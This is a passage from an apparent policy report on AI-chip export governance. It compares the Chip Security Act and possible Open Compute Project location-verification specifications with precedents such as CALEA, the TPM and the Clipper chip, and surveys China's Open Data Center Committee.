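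TPM 2.0 eased the conflict by letting manufacturers choose from a list of algorithms that includes Chinese ones, whereas version 1.2 required particular algorithms. China voted for the new version in 2015, and Microsoft notes that it may spare manufacturers from making exceptions for certain countries.

Some exceptions remained. Microsoft's requirement for new PCs took effect in China in 2018, two years later than elsewhere, according to TechRepublic's *Windows 11* (2021). Digital Trends, citing Tom's Hardware, reported that Microsoft could also let manufacturers ship Windows 11 machines without an active TPM if the machines were for special purposes or had customized software. As an example of a customized national version, it gave the Windows 10 edition for China's government, which lets the government use its own encryption.

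China objected to the TPM largely because of whose cryptography it used, so replaceable algorithms could meet much of that objection. They would not address China's objection to location verification, which the United States wants mainly to keep advanced chips out of China.

### CALEA and its safe harbor

Before 1994, American telephone companies had to help with court-ordered wiretaps but did not have to build networks in which wiretaps would work. The FBI feared that digital switches, call forwarding and mobile phones would leave it with court orders it could not carry out. Congress responded in October 1994 with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). Section 103 requires a carrier, when it receives a court order or other lawful authorization, to be able to:

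1. isolate the target's communications and let the government intercept them;
2. provide "call-identifying information", such as the numbers dialed, if it is reasonably available to the carrier;
3. deliver both in a form that the agency can send to its own premises;
4. do this unobtrusively, while protecting the privacy of everyone the order does not cover.

The same section bars law-enforcement agencies from requiring a particular equipment design or blocking a new service. Congress also authorized $500 million to compensate carriers for changing older equipment. A carrier that fails to comply can face a court order and a fine of up to $10,000 a day.

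These duties are broad, and a carrier could spend heavily on equipment and still not know whether a court would find it adequate. Section 107 addresses this with a safe harbor, a legal rule that treats a company as compliant if it follows a named or qualifying standard. Congress described which standards qualify rather than naming one. A carrier or manufacturer complies if it meets "publicly available technical requirements or standards" that an industry association or standard-setting organization has adopted for the purpose, or that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has set.

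Suppose a carrier bought a switch that followed such a standard, and the FBI found that the switch did not report when somebody left a conference call. The FBI could not win a case against the carrier for that omission. It would have to persuade the FCC that the standard was deficient, and the FCC could then change the requirements for everyone.

The standard stays voluntary, but a carrier that complies in another way has to prove that its method meets the law. If industry writes no standard, carriers still have the duty, so companies gain nothing by stalling and are left uncertain about how to comply.

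### J-STD-025 and the FBI's complaint

The Telecommunications Industry Association and another industry group published J-STD-025 in December 1997. It describes how a carrier's switch delivers wiretapped calls to the police. One kind of channel carries the conversation, and another carries messages about the call, such as when it started and ended and who was on the other end. For mobile phones, the messages include the location of the antenna at the start and end of the call.

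Both sides of the privacy debate objected. In March 1998 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, petitioned the FCC to remove the location data and to limit what carriers handed over from data networks. The Justice Department and the FBI petitioned to add nine missing capabilities, which people in the industry came to call the "punch list".

In an August 1999 ruling, the FCC kept the location and data-network provisions and added six of the FBI's nine capabilities. Industry and privacy groups challenged four of the six in court, and in *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2000) the federal appeals court in Washington struck those four down.

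| FBI request | FCC, 1999 | Appeals court, 2000 | FCC, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference calls that the target set up, including talk while the target is on hold | Added | Not challenged | In force |
| Exact timing of call messages | Added | Not challenged | In force |
| Notice when people join, leave or are put on hold | Added | Struck down | Restored |
| Keys the target presses to use features such as call forwarding | Added | Struck down | Restored |
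| Network signals such as ringing and busy tones | Added | Struck down | Restored |
| Digits dialed after a call connects | Added | Struck down | Restored |
| Three checks on whether the wiretap is working or the target's services have changed | Refused | Not at issue | Still refused |

The court found that the FCC had not explained why the four capabilities counted as call-identifying information, and had not properly considered the cost to customers or the effect on privacy. It did not hold that the capabilities were illegal. Digits dialed after a call connects were the clearest problem. Some people enter another phone number at that point, to use a calling card, but others enter a bank account number or a password. Police can get a list of dialed numbers under a much weaker legal test than they need for the content of a call.

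The court sided with the FCC on location. Congress had specifically limited when police could use call-identifying information to learn where somebody was, which the court took as a sign that Congress thought such information could include location.

In April 2002 the FCC restored all four capabilities, explained its reasons more fully, and gave carriers until the end of June to provide them. The FBI got two-thirds of its list, more than four years after it petitioned and nearly eight years after Congress passed the law. Under the safe harbor, industry wrote the first draft and the FBI had to argue in public for every addition, although industry could not settle the matter alone.

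J-STD-025 had force because a statute had already imposed a duty on every carrier, backed by a regulator and fines. OCP has no such legal backing for location verification today. If a law included a similar safe harbor, OCP's members would have a strong reason to write the standard themselves before a regulator did.

CALEA posed an easier engineering problem than a chip location check would, though. A wiretap runs in the carrier's switch, which the person under surveillance never touches. The carrier may resent the expense, but it isn't hiding anything. A location check would run inside a chip that belongs to the person the government wants to check, and that person could take the chip apart.

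### The Internet Engineering Task Force's refusal

In 1999, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) had to decide whether to accommodate wiretapping in its standards. After a long debate among participants, its leadership announced in RFC 2804, *IETF Policy on Wiretapping* (May 2000), that the IETF would not consider wiretapping requirements when creating or maintaining its standards.

RFC 2804 took no position on whether wiretapping is right. It argued that the IETF writes standards for the whole world, while wiretapping laws differ between countries. It also argued that wiretapping functions make a protocol more complicated and therefore harder to secure. But it favored publishing the designs of any wiretapping systems that companies built, so that outsiders could find the flaws.

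The refusal kept wiretapping out of the Internet's core protocols but not off the Internet. Cisco published its own interception design through the IETF in 2004, as an informational document, not a standard. The FCC extended CALEA to broadband providers and many Internet telephone services in 2005, and the appeals court in Washington upheld the extension in 2006. Other industry bodies wrote the standards that carriers needed.

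OCP could also decline governance features as a matter of policy. It has some of the same reasons, since its members sell in many countries and Caliptra's engineers already worry about adding functions to a root of trust. If a government required location verification anyway, chipmakers would have to follow a design developed elsewhere, and OCP's members would have less say in how it fitted their servers.

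### Intrusions into interception systems

The clearest case of someone turning a lawful wiretapping system against its users happened in Greece. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders altered the software in Vodafone Greece's telephone switches and activated interception functions that the manufacturer, Ericsson, had included for police use. They listened to more than 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

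The 2024 intrusions into American carriers were much larger, but less is publicly known about the interception systems. In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a Chinese hacking group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several carriers and might have had access to the systems they use for court-ordered wiretaps. On November 13 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirmed part of this. They said hackers affiliated with the Chinese government had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied certain information that was subject to US law-enforcement requests under court orders. China has denied involvement.

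That last finding is serious because such information could reveal to a foreign government which of its agents the FBI was watching. But the joint statement did not say that the hackers entered through the interception systems or used them to listen to calls. The statement is therefore weaker evidence than the Greek case for the claim that CALEA itself caused the breach.

Section 105 of CALEA already addressed part of the danger by requiring a carrier's own employee to take a deliberate step before any interception in its switching premises begins. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that this section also requires carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access, but it withdrew the ruling in November 2025 under new leadership.

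For AI chips, the danger depends heavily on which governance feature a specification includes. An intruder who broke into a landmark server could learn roughly where chips were, or falsify the results of location checks. Renewable licenses would be a far more valuable target. Someone who stole the issuer's signing key could grant unlimited computing to any chip that accepted it, and someone who kept the issuer offline could slow down every chip whose allowance ran out.

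## The Chip Security Act: a United States mandate for exported AI chips

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a reliable way to show that they have not been diverted to China or another forbidden destination. Congress had not passed it by December 4, 2026, but House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill. It would create a legal duty to track exported chips, which OCP cannot impose. But the latest detailed text names no standards body, and some companies could comply without adding any new function to the chip.

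### The bill's status

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that it had approved the bill on March 26. In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding a revised version to the House's defense bill.

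Bloomberg's Eastland reported on December 4 that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval the leaders needed. The same package would include two related bills, one to block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and one to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Eastland's unnamed sources said the three bills had undergone "minimal changes" and that the package could appear within days.

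The Chip Security Act will probably become law as part of the defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Act could still be dropped, because the administration often asks for changes at this stage. In 2025, with White House support, Nvidia led a successful effort to remove another chip measure from the defense bill.

The provisions described below come from Huizenga's June amendment, which is a proposal. The final deadlines and wording may differ.

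### What the Commerce Department would have to do

The amendment assigns the work to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department runs export controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The dates in the table would apply if the president signed the bill on December 20, 2026.

| Deadline | Action | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Begin assessing possible mechanisms and their costs | December 20, 2026 |
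| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms Commerce plans to propose | July 18, 2027 |
| 270 days | Publish a proposed rule | September 16, 2027 |
| One year | Issue the final rule | December 20, 2027 |
| Two years, then annually for three years | Assess possible enhancements | December 2028 to December 2031 |
| Within two years of each assessment | Require enhancements, if Commerce considers them appropriate | As late as December 2033 |

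This is a tight schedule for a new OCP specification. Caliptra took about 17 months to get from version 0.5 to version 1.0, and Commerce would have only 12 to finish its rule. The initial requirement would also be limited to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the law takes effect. OCP's members could standardize an existing kind of location check, but a function nobody had built yet would have to wait for the enhancements.

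The enhancements suit OCP better. Commerce would have to study how owners might tamper with a mechanism, what large-scale cheating would cost, and whether the mechanism would create new vulnerabilities. The department could also support research on threat models and on sharing information over a product's life. OCP's security engineers and S.A.F.E. reviewers already do some of this work.

The rule would cover advanced AI chips for data centers and the computers that contain them, but not ordinary processors or network switch chips. The amendment doesn't fully settle who would be responsible, so Commerce would have to clarify which chip designers, server makers and distributors the rule applied to. The amendment would not direct Commerce to regulate a company that only manufactures chips for others, as TSMC does for Nvidia.

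A breach would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows criminal fines of up to $1 million and prison sentences of up to 20 years. Commerce could keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and demand the information it needs for that record from anyone who designed, sold or shipped the chip. The final rule may require companies to tell BIS when a check fails or somebody has tampered with a chip.

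The amendment also extends the 2018 act's exemption from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that companies normally use to challenge federal rules in court. Telephone companies won a court ruling against parts of the FCC's wiretapping requirements, but chip companies would have a harder time challenging Commerce, so they would have more reason to influence the rule before Commerce finished it. A completed OCP specification would be a good way to do that.

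Commerce could waive the requirements, but only after finding all of the following:

- The mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness.
- They are inconsistent with national security interests.
- Existing export powers have not dealt adequately with competition from foreign chips that the law does not cover.

It would have to give Congress a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days beforehand, and saying only that the checks were expensive would not be enough.

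### The permitted mechanisms

The bill's term "chip security mechanism" covers location verification inside a chip, physical inspections, declarations by companies, timed checks through landmark servers, and any other method that Commerce thinks can show with significant confidence that a chip has not been illegally diverted.

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company buys 8,000 AI chips and secretly sends 400 of them, or 5 percent, to China. An inspector could pick 60 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. The chance of picking at least one missing chip is

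1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 95 percent

A small sample is therefore enough to detect a fairly large theft. But the company could put false serial numbers on other chips, so the inspector should also have each chip sign a random number with its private key. The inspection would show only where the chips were that day.

Company declarations would be much less intrusive. The amendment calls them "attestations", but they are unrelated to the signed firmware reports, also called attestations, that chips produce. An American company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considered reliable would periodically confirm that it could account for all its chips. Commerce would also have to be satisfied that an American company or its subsidiary kept secure control of the chips, including during repair and disposal.

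This option could weaken support for a location-verification specification at OCP. Employees of Google, Meta and Microsoft held half the project seats on OCP's Steering Committee in September 2025. These companies could probably use declarations for their overseas data centers, and would then have little reason to let an outside landmark contact their chips. AMD and Nvidia would need a technical check more, because they also sell to foreign cloud companies whose declarations Commerce might not accept.

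Ping-based checks use the landmark method and round-trip calculation explained earlier. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank IAPS, notes that these checks give little information while chips are in a warehouse or on a ship, because the chips are switched off. It recommends combining methods, for example by running ping-based checks routinely and sending inspectors when a result looks wrong. Video inspections cost less than in-person visits, but an owner could stage or fabricate the footage.

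Commerce could require different mechanisms depending on the region and the company. It might accept Microsoft's declaration for a data center in Ireland while requiring landmark checks and inspections from a new cloud company in Malaysia. A specification would be most useful for the landmark checks, because equipment from several companies has to exchange messages.

### Limits in the June text

The amendment would not direct Commerce to require anything that may hinder a chip's function. Its two examples are a kill switch and geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. It also would not direct Commerce to require physical hardware changes for location verification. The rule could therefore include a firmware update, but Congress would not be ordering a new circuit in Caliptra or a sealed enclosure around the chip.

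These limits are weaker than a ban because the amendment states that nothing in it should be read to "direct" the Secretary to take these steps. That leaves open whether the Secretary could take them under other powers. A chipmaker worried about later demands would want Congress to write "authorize" as well as "direct".

The requirements also would not apply to chips inside the United States. That exempts most American data centers, but it also means a shell company could buy chips in Texas and smuggle them to China without requesting an export license or installing the tracking software. Even if chipmakers built the tracking function into every chip, the bill would not require American owners to use it.

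The June text includes only one of the three governance features discussed earlier, location verification. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the act, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 requiring a license to operate an advanced chip. Each chip would have to verify its license before connecting. The Chip Security Act would only reveal where a diverted chip was, not disable it.

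### How an OCP specification could become a means of compliance

Suppose OCP published a specification called Location Check 1.0. It might set the format of the landmark's challenge, the longest time a chip could take to sign a reply, and how the chip's private key must be protected. The specification would be voluntary when published. The government could give it legal effect in several ways, but the June text doesn't require any of them.

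The most direct way to make an OCP specification binding is incorporation by reference, in which an agency names a published standard in a regulation. Commerce's rule could require covered chips in certain countries to "comply with OCP Location Check 1.0". A chipmaker that ignored the specification would then break export law.

The Office of the Federal Register has to approve each incorporation and checks that the document is reasonably available to the public. OCP publishes its specifications for free, so they should pass this test easily, but the approval covers only the named edition. If researchers found a flaw and OCP released version 1.1, the rule would still require version 1.0 until Commerce changed it. This limit protects chipmakers from new duties written by OCP, but it could leave them following a method that smugglers knew how to defeat.

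A safe harbor would be more flexible. Commerce could treat a chip that passed Location Check 1.0 as compliant while allowing companies to prove that other methods worked equally well, much as Congress did for telephone companies under CALEA. The June text contains no safe harbor, but its broad definition of acceptable mechanisms probably lets Commerce create one. This seems the best fit for OCP, because the bill already provides for requirements that vary and a company with a better method could use it.

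Commerce could act sooner through export licenses, because it can attach conditions to them without the Chip Security Act. For example, a license to ship 8,000 chips to Malaysia could require each chip to support Location Check 1.0 and answer a landmark every week. These conditions would only cover exports that need a license, and they could differ from one license to another.

A January 2026 rule shows that Commerce is willing to attach technical requirements to chip sales. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes how BIS began to permit exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* lists four conditions for applicants, including independent testing in the United States to verify the chips' performance and security. Commerce could similarly ask a laboratory, perhaps a S.A.F.E. reviewer,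 to test a chip's location check. The H200 rule did not require a location check, and Nvidia has since stopped selling H200 chips under these licenses.

Federal purchasing is the remaining route. An agency could require Location Check 1.0 in its contracts, as the Department of Defense did with the TPM, and a chipmaker might then include the function in all its chips. The contract requirement alone would do little against smuggling, because the smuggled chips belong to other buyers. Federal orders would mainly help by paying for development and testing before a wider rule took effect.

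### OCP and the federal test for a consensus standards body

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use standards from "voluntary consensus standards bodies" where practical, in regulation and purchasing. The White House Office of Management and Budget defines these bodies in Circular A-119, a policy document last revised in 2016. If an agency writes its own standard when a suitable consensus standard exists, it has to explain why.

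The circular sets five criteria. The table compares them with OCP's published rules and its Steering Committee in September 2025.

| Criterion | What OCP does | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to interested parties | Organizations can join for $5,000 a year and anyone can read the final specifications, but some drafting may happen under nondisclosure agreements | Mostly met |
| Balance, with no single interest dominating | Hyperscalers held six of 12 project seats, chip companies five and Nokia one | Doubtful |
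| Due process | OCP publishes its procedures and circulates drafts, but has no known duty to answer written objections | Partly met |
| An appeals process | None appears in the published approval steps | Apparently not met |
| Consensus | A majority of project representatives approves a specification | Doubtful |

It is debatable whether the balance criterion was met. Buyers and sellers of chips each had a large share of the seats, and no company had more than two. That may be balanced enough for an ordinary server specification, but a location check also affects export-control agencies, foreign customers and the people whose data the chips process, and none of these groups had a representative.

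Majority voting alone doesn't disqualify OCP, because the circular defines consensus as "general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity", provided that participants consider objections fairly. However, an OCP majority can approve a specification without any published duty to resolve the minority's objections. OCP's bylaws might contain an appeals process or other protections, but based on its published approval steps, it probably doesn't qualify.

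OCP does well on intellectual property. Under the circular, patent holders should license the patents required to implement a standard on reasonable, nondiscriminatory terms, and OCP's contributors agree to license theirs without a fee.

If OCP failed the test, Commerce could still use an OCP specification. The circular allows agencies to use standards from other kinds of organizations, and such standards are common in information technology. But Commerce would lose a strong argument for choosing OCP's specification over writing its own, and a company that disliked the specification could point to the missing safeguards.

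OCP could fix most of this by creating an appeals panel and requiring written answers to objections. It could also ask an international standards body to adopt a finished specification, as the Trusted Computing Group did with the TPM. But national standards bodies, including China's, would then vote on a feature designed largely to keep chips out of China, so changing OCP's own procedures looks easier. Commerce could also have its own agency, NIST, write the requirement and borrow technical details from OCP.

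### Arguments over feasibility and cost

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster gave a different account of Nvidia's view in an interview with MIT Technology Review published on November 12. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports him saying that Nvidia's representatives reacted to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this", but "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

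Foster is a cosponsor of the bill and is describing private conversations, so his account alone would be weak evidence. He has made the underlying claim since at least May 2025, when he told Reuters that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the necessary technology. Independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop" and points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chip. Together, this evidence makes it hard to believe that a basic location check is infeasible.

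It is harder to know how well the checks would work across hundreds of thousands of chips. Trade associations wanted the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before Congress required it. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a catch-22, since companies would have to deploy the technology widely before anyone could validate it at that scale. Starting with a few large foreign buyers would be a reasonable compromise, and the bill allows it because Commerce can vary its requirements by region and company.

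*Location Verification for AI Chips*, also from IAPS, estimates that software that uses response times to verify chips' locations would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Infobae reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September 2026 that pinging was the cheapest of the options it compared.

A full program would cost more than its software. If landmarks checked 100,000 chips every day and ordinary network faults caused one check in a thousand to fail, someone would have to deal with 100 false alarms a day. The June text would let Commerce give companies time to repeat a check or repair a fault before reporting it, but large cloud companies would still need staff to handle the failures.

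The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that the mechanisms would also need extra components and use more power, which could slow AI development. This objection was more serious for the version introduced in 2025. A check that needs no physical hardware change and requires one signature a day from a chip would use a negligible part of the chip's computing power.

### New vulnerabilities and the Clipper chip

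The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also warns that attackers could exploit a location mechanism to find chips in sensitive facilities or disable them. It compares the bill with the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993.

The Clipper chip encrypted telephone calls, but the government planned to keep a copy of every chip's key. The chip attached a short block of data to each call that would let investigators with legal authority recover the key for that call. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could make encrypted calls that investigators could not read. The receiving chip used only a 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values, to decide whether the block was genuine, so a user could try random blocks until one passed.

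Blaze's attack let Clipper's users shut the government out, which is different from the unauthorized access through the backdoor that the Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes. The episode is therefore better evidence that owners will defeat a control they dislike than that outsiders will break in through it. That is still a serious concern for location verification, because a chip's owner may be the one smuggling it.

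A landmark check is less dangerous than Clipper in one important way, because nobody has to store a copy of the chip's private key. The landmark needs only the public key to check the chip's signature, and an intruder in the landmark server could not use that key to read the chip's data or impersonate the chip.

New firmware can contain mistakes, though, and a badly written location check might let an attacker into other parts of the chip. The NSA kept Clipper's encryption method secret until 1998, which limited outside review. A public OCP specification and a S.A.F.E. review of each implementation would give researchers a better chance of finding flaws early.

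A kill switch would be more dangerous. An earlier Senate version required officials to study ways of changing the function of illegally acquired chips, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy had good reason to worry about that. Nvidia made a similar argument in August 2025, saying there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). The June text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, so this objection now applies mainly to what a later Congress might add.

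Both sides accept that somebody will try to cheat. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says that owners can easily fake the locations their chips report, and that estimates from network delays are often imprecise. Senator Tom Cotton's office concedes in a March 2026 letter that "no tool is foolproof". A location check can still be worthwhile if it makes smuggling more expensive. To hide 5,000 chips, an owner would need a way to fake signed replies for all of them, and a sudden change in response times could prompt an inspection.

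Verifying a chip's location also does not establish who is using it. An AI chip in Singapore might belong to Google, or to a shell company that rents it to a Chinese developer. Commerce's proposed record of each chip's user would help, but companies could hide the real customer behind several intermediaries. Location verification therefore has to be combined with rules on remote access, which Commerce began to impose in November 2026.

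Foreign customers may object even if the technology is secure. In Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the trade association ITI warned that some governments already distrust American technology, and that checking the work done on a chip would increase that distrust. ITI was criticizing an earlier version of the Act that mentioned "workload verification methods". The June version drops that phrase and asks Commerce to accommodate other countries' privacy and data laws. A public specification could reassure buyers further by showing exactly what information leaves the chip.

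### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a location-tracking tool that could make a common specification seem unnecessary. Fleet Intelligence, introduced in December 2025, lets data-center operators monitor their Nvidia chips. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in AI computing) outside the United States to use the tool. The announcement came the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify in private to House members.

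The timing probably reflects political pressure. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, is under investigation in the United States and Singapore over possible smuggling to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export-control laws.

The operator installs a small open-source program on each server, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The program reads information about the chips and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service, but cannot change how the chips work. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the system uses this information and communication delays to estimate whether chips are where they should be. Operators can show the results to BIS during an audit.

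The tool is free, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, and Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 data-center chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the company will also check customers' sites after delivery. This combination of remote checks and visits is close to what IAPS recommends.

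Fleet Intelligence is also much further along than anything at OCP. It needs no new hardware or committee vote, and Nvidia can make it a condition of sale. It could plausibly satisfy the Chip Security Act, since Commerce may accept any mechanism that gives the department significant confidence. A rule based on Fleet Intelligence would have wide reach because of Nvidia's market share.

The public evidence does not yet show that the system can catch a determined smuggler. TecnoAndroid reports that cryptographic attestation in Fleet Intelligence works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Without a signed identity, an owner could more easily pass off one machine's report as another's. Transformer explains that the H100 can sign its identity and that researchers have used this in location tests, so the gap may be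 fixable.

Nvidia also hasn't said when the requirement takes effect or exactly how it will verify locations during an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse. Nvidia could stop supplying them, but it would lose sales.

That conflict of interest is the main reason to want a check independent of Nvidia. After the House interviewed Huang and Nvidia's top lawyer in early December, Representative Gregory Meeks said the company "had no real person in charge" of export-control compliance. Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties shared this concern. Meeks was interpreting closed-door testimony, and Nvidia had announced a new chief compliance officer post on November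 30, just before the interviews. Even so, a regulator that sees only what Nvidia's service reports has to trust a company that profits from the exports it is checking.

A common specification could separate these roles. Nvidia, AMD and other chipmakers would build the same challenge-and-reply protocol into their firmware, and BIS or an independent contractor would run the landmarks. BIS could then check a data center with several brands of chip without relying on each maker's cloud service. An outside laboratory could test whether all the chips met the same limit on signing time.

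Nvidia would have less reason to support this now that it has its own system, and might prefer a specification based closely on Fleet Intelligence. OCP's members could still start from Nvidia's open-source program, replace the Nvidia-run service with a published interface, and let each operator or regulator choose who receives the results. If they wait until Commerce has based its rule on Fleet Intelligence, AMD and smaller chipmakers may have to copy a competitor's product to sell abroad.

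## China's Open Data Center Committee and Chinese companies in the Open Compute Project

The Open Data Center Committee (ODCC) is China's closest counterpart to OCP. Its founders were Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, two state-owned telephone companies and a government research institute. It publishes voluntary specifications for servers, networks and data-center buildings. A few Chinese companies also take part in OCP. If OCP adopted location verification, ODCC could ignore it, write a Chinese version, or match it under an agreement between the US and Chinese governments.

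### Project Scorpio and the founding of ODCC

In late 2011, about six months after Facebook launched OCP, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent started Project Scorpio with support from Intel. They wanted servers delivered as complete racks with shared power, cooling and management. In DatacenterDynamics' *China's open source initiative starts with server standards*, ODCC vice chairman Baohong He said that government bodies, research institutes or manufacturers had driven most earlier Chinese computing innovations. Server buyers drove Scorpio, much as Facebook drove OCP. The research firm Gartner expected Scorpio racks to make up at least half of the servers that Alibaba and Baidu bought in 2015.

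The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, joined Scorpio in 2012. ODCC followed Scorpio in 2014 and extended its work to modular data centers. UNEP Copenhagen Climate Centre's *Open Data Center Committee (ODCC)* lists CAICT as a co-sponsor alongside China Telecom, China Mobile and the three internet companies, with Intel as a consultant.

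Scorpio's racks gradually came to resemble OCP's. According to a history reposted by BestHub, the first version kept the traditional 19-inch width because the engineers worried about the cost and strength of OCP's 21-inch Open Rack. The second version moved to 21 inches in 2013. Data Center Knowledge describes Scorpio 3.0 as almost identical to Open Rack 3.0 "in its overall philosophy", and attributes this to similar materials, technologies and uses. The designs converged without a government order, though the groups had some contact because Scorpio's leaders joined an OCP committee.

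### How ODCC differs from OCP

The table compares the two organizations. The ODCC fees and structure come from an August 2018 profile by TTC, a Japanese telecommunications standards body, and may have changed.

| | OCP | ODCC |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Facebook, Intel, Rackspace, Goldman Sachs and Andy Bechtolsheim | Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, China Telecom, China Mobile and CAICT |
| Government role | No government seat on the board | A ministry's research institute is a founder and supplies officers |
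| Annual fee | $5,000 to $50,000, with a separate rate for startups | 20,000 yuan for users, 50,000 or 100,000 for suppliers (about $3,000 to $14,000) |
| Leadership | Board and Steering Committee | Policy-making committee, with an office and working groups |
| Approval of a specification | Majority vote of project representatives | Voting rule unclear |

CAICT's staff hold several of ODCC's main posts. One ODCC vice chairman is also deputy head of data-center research at a CAICT institute, according to the UNEP Copenhagen Climate Centre's profile *Li Jie*. The IEEE 802.3 Working Group, which writes Ethernet standards, sent its May 2019 *Liaison Communication* to four ODCC officers, three with CAICT email addresses and one with a Huawei address.

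The ministry can learn about a proposal early and has people in a position to discourage one it dislikes, but this does not mean that it dictates ODCC's specifications. Companies write much of the technical content and pay for the equipment.

ODCC's published work mostly concerns equipment and energy use. Alibaba Cloud's *Fangsheng Open Source Project Wins Awards at ODCC 2020* (2020) reports that Alibaba released server, cabinet and power specifications at ODCC's summit that year, along with matching tests and a prototype that followed the specifications. Alibaba Cloud's *Highlights of the 2022 ODCC Summit* (2022) reports 55 results that year, including guidelines on liquid cooling and high-speed networks. American companies have also contributed; Intel (2022), for example, describes writing an ODCC white paper on data-center power density with CAICT.

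ODCC's best-known AI hardware project is ETH-X, which Tencent and CAICT began in 2024. It uses Ethernet to join many AI chips into one large machine, known in China as a supernode. OCP has since started a project on Ethernet links between AI chips, with much the same aim. No ODCC specification appears to require location verification, reporting of computing use or renewable licenses.

A Chinese governance feature might come from a body other than ODCC. China's national committee for cybersecurity standards handles much of the security work, and several groups compete to set standards for AI servers. *中国电子工业标准化技术协会 2025 年第三批团体标准项目汇总表* (2025), a project list from the electronics standards association CESA, includes planned standards for supernodes, for links between AI chips, and for training one model on chips from different makers, each on a six-month schedule. According to SESEC, a European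 office that follows Chinese standards, CESA also helped found an Open Compute Technology Committee with Baidu and China Mobile.

China can also use a national standard. UDN's *為「算力大動脈」打基礎 陸首個RDMA高速網絡國家標準立項* reports that authorities recently approved the drafting of a standard for managing networks in AI clusters. Sugon, a supercomputer maker, leads the work, and CAICT and the chipmaker Moore Threads take part. The standard would cover monitoring and fault location. Records from that monitoring could help show which chips trained a model together, although the drafters' stated purpose is to make clusters easier to run.

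### Chinese companies in OCP

Wikipedia's entry on OCP lists Alibaba and Lenovo among more than 400 members as of February 2025. Alibaba, at least, remains active. Cisco's *Build the open infrastructure powering the AI era* (2026), a page for that year's OCP summit, features Alibaba Cloud beside Microsoft and AMD, although companies can appear at a summit without being members.

Chinese participation used to be broader, or at least more visible. The Open Compute Project's *OCP China Day 2020 Drives Open Source Innovation in the Region* (2020) describes a Beijing event with nearly 600 attendees, hosted by the server maker Inspur. It names Alibaba, Baidu, China Mobile, Tencent and the AI chip company Enflame among the OCP members that presented. It is unclear how many are still members.

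These companies have also contributed to OCP specifications and used them. In 2019 Baidu, Facebook and Microsoft contributed the specification for the OCP Accelerator Module, which sets a common size and connector for AI chips. AMD used the format for its MI300X, as did the Chinese company Biren for its BR100. Huawei also planned to use Open Rack in its new public-cloud data centers worldwide, according to The Fast Mode's *Huawei Plans to Adopt OCP's Open Rack in Cloud Datacenters Globally*.

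The module is a useful precedent because it concerns AI chips directly and had a Chinese company among its authors. The precedent is limited, however, because a location check would not benefit Biren as the module did. The module gave Biren access to servers that other companies had already designed, and Biren gave up only some freedom over the shape of its product.

Chinese members would have little formal power to stop a location check at OCP. No Chinese company was among the board members that DIGITIMES listed in October 2025, and none employed any of the Steering Committee's project representatives that September. Alibaba could comment on a draft and vote for project leads, but ignoring the finished specification in its own purchases would probably matter more.

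### What United States export rules allow

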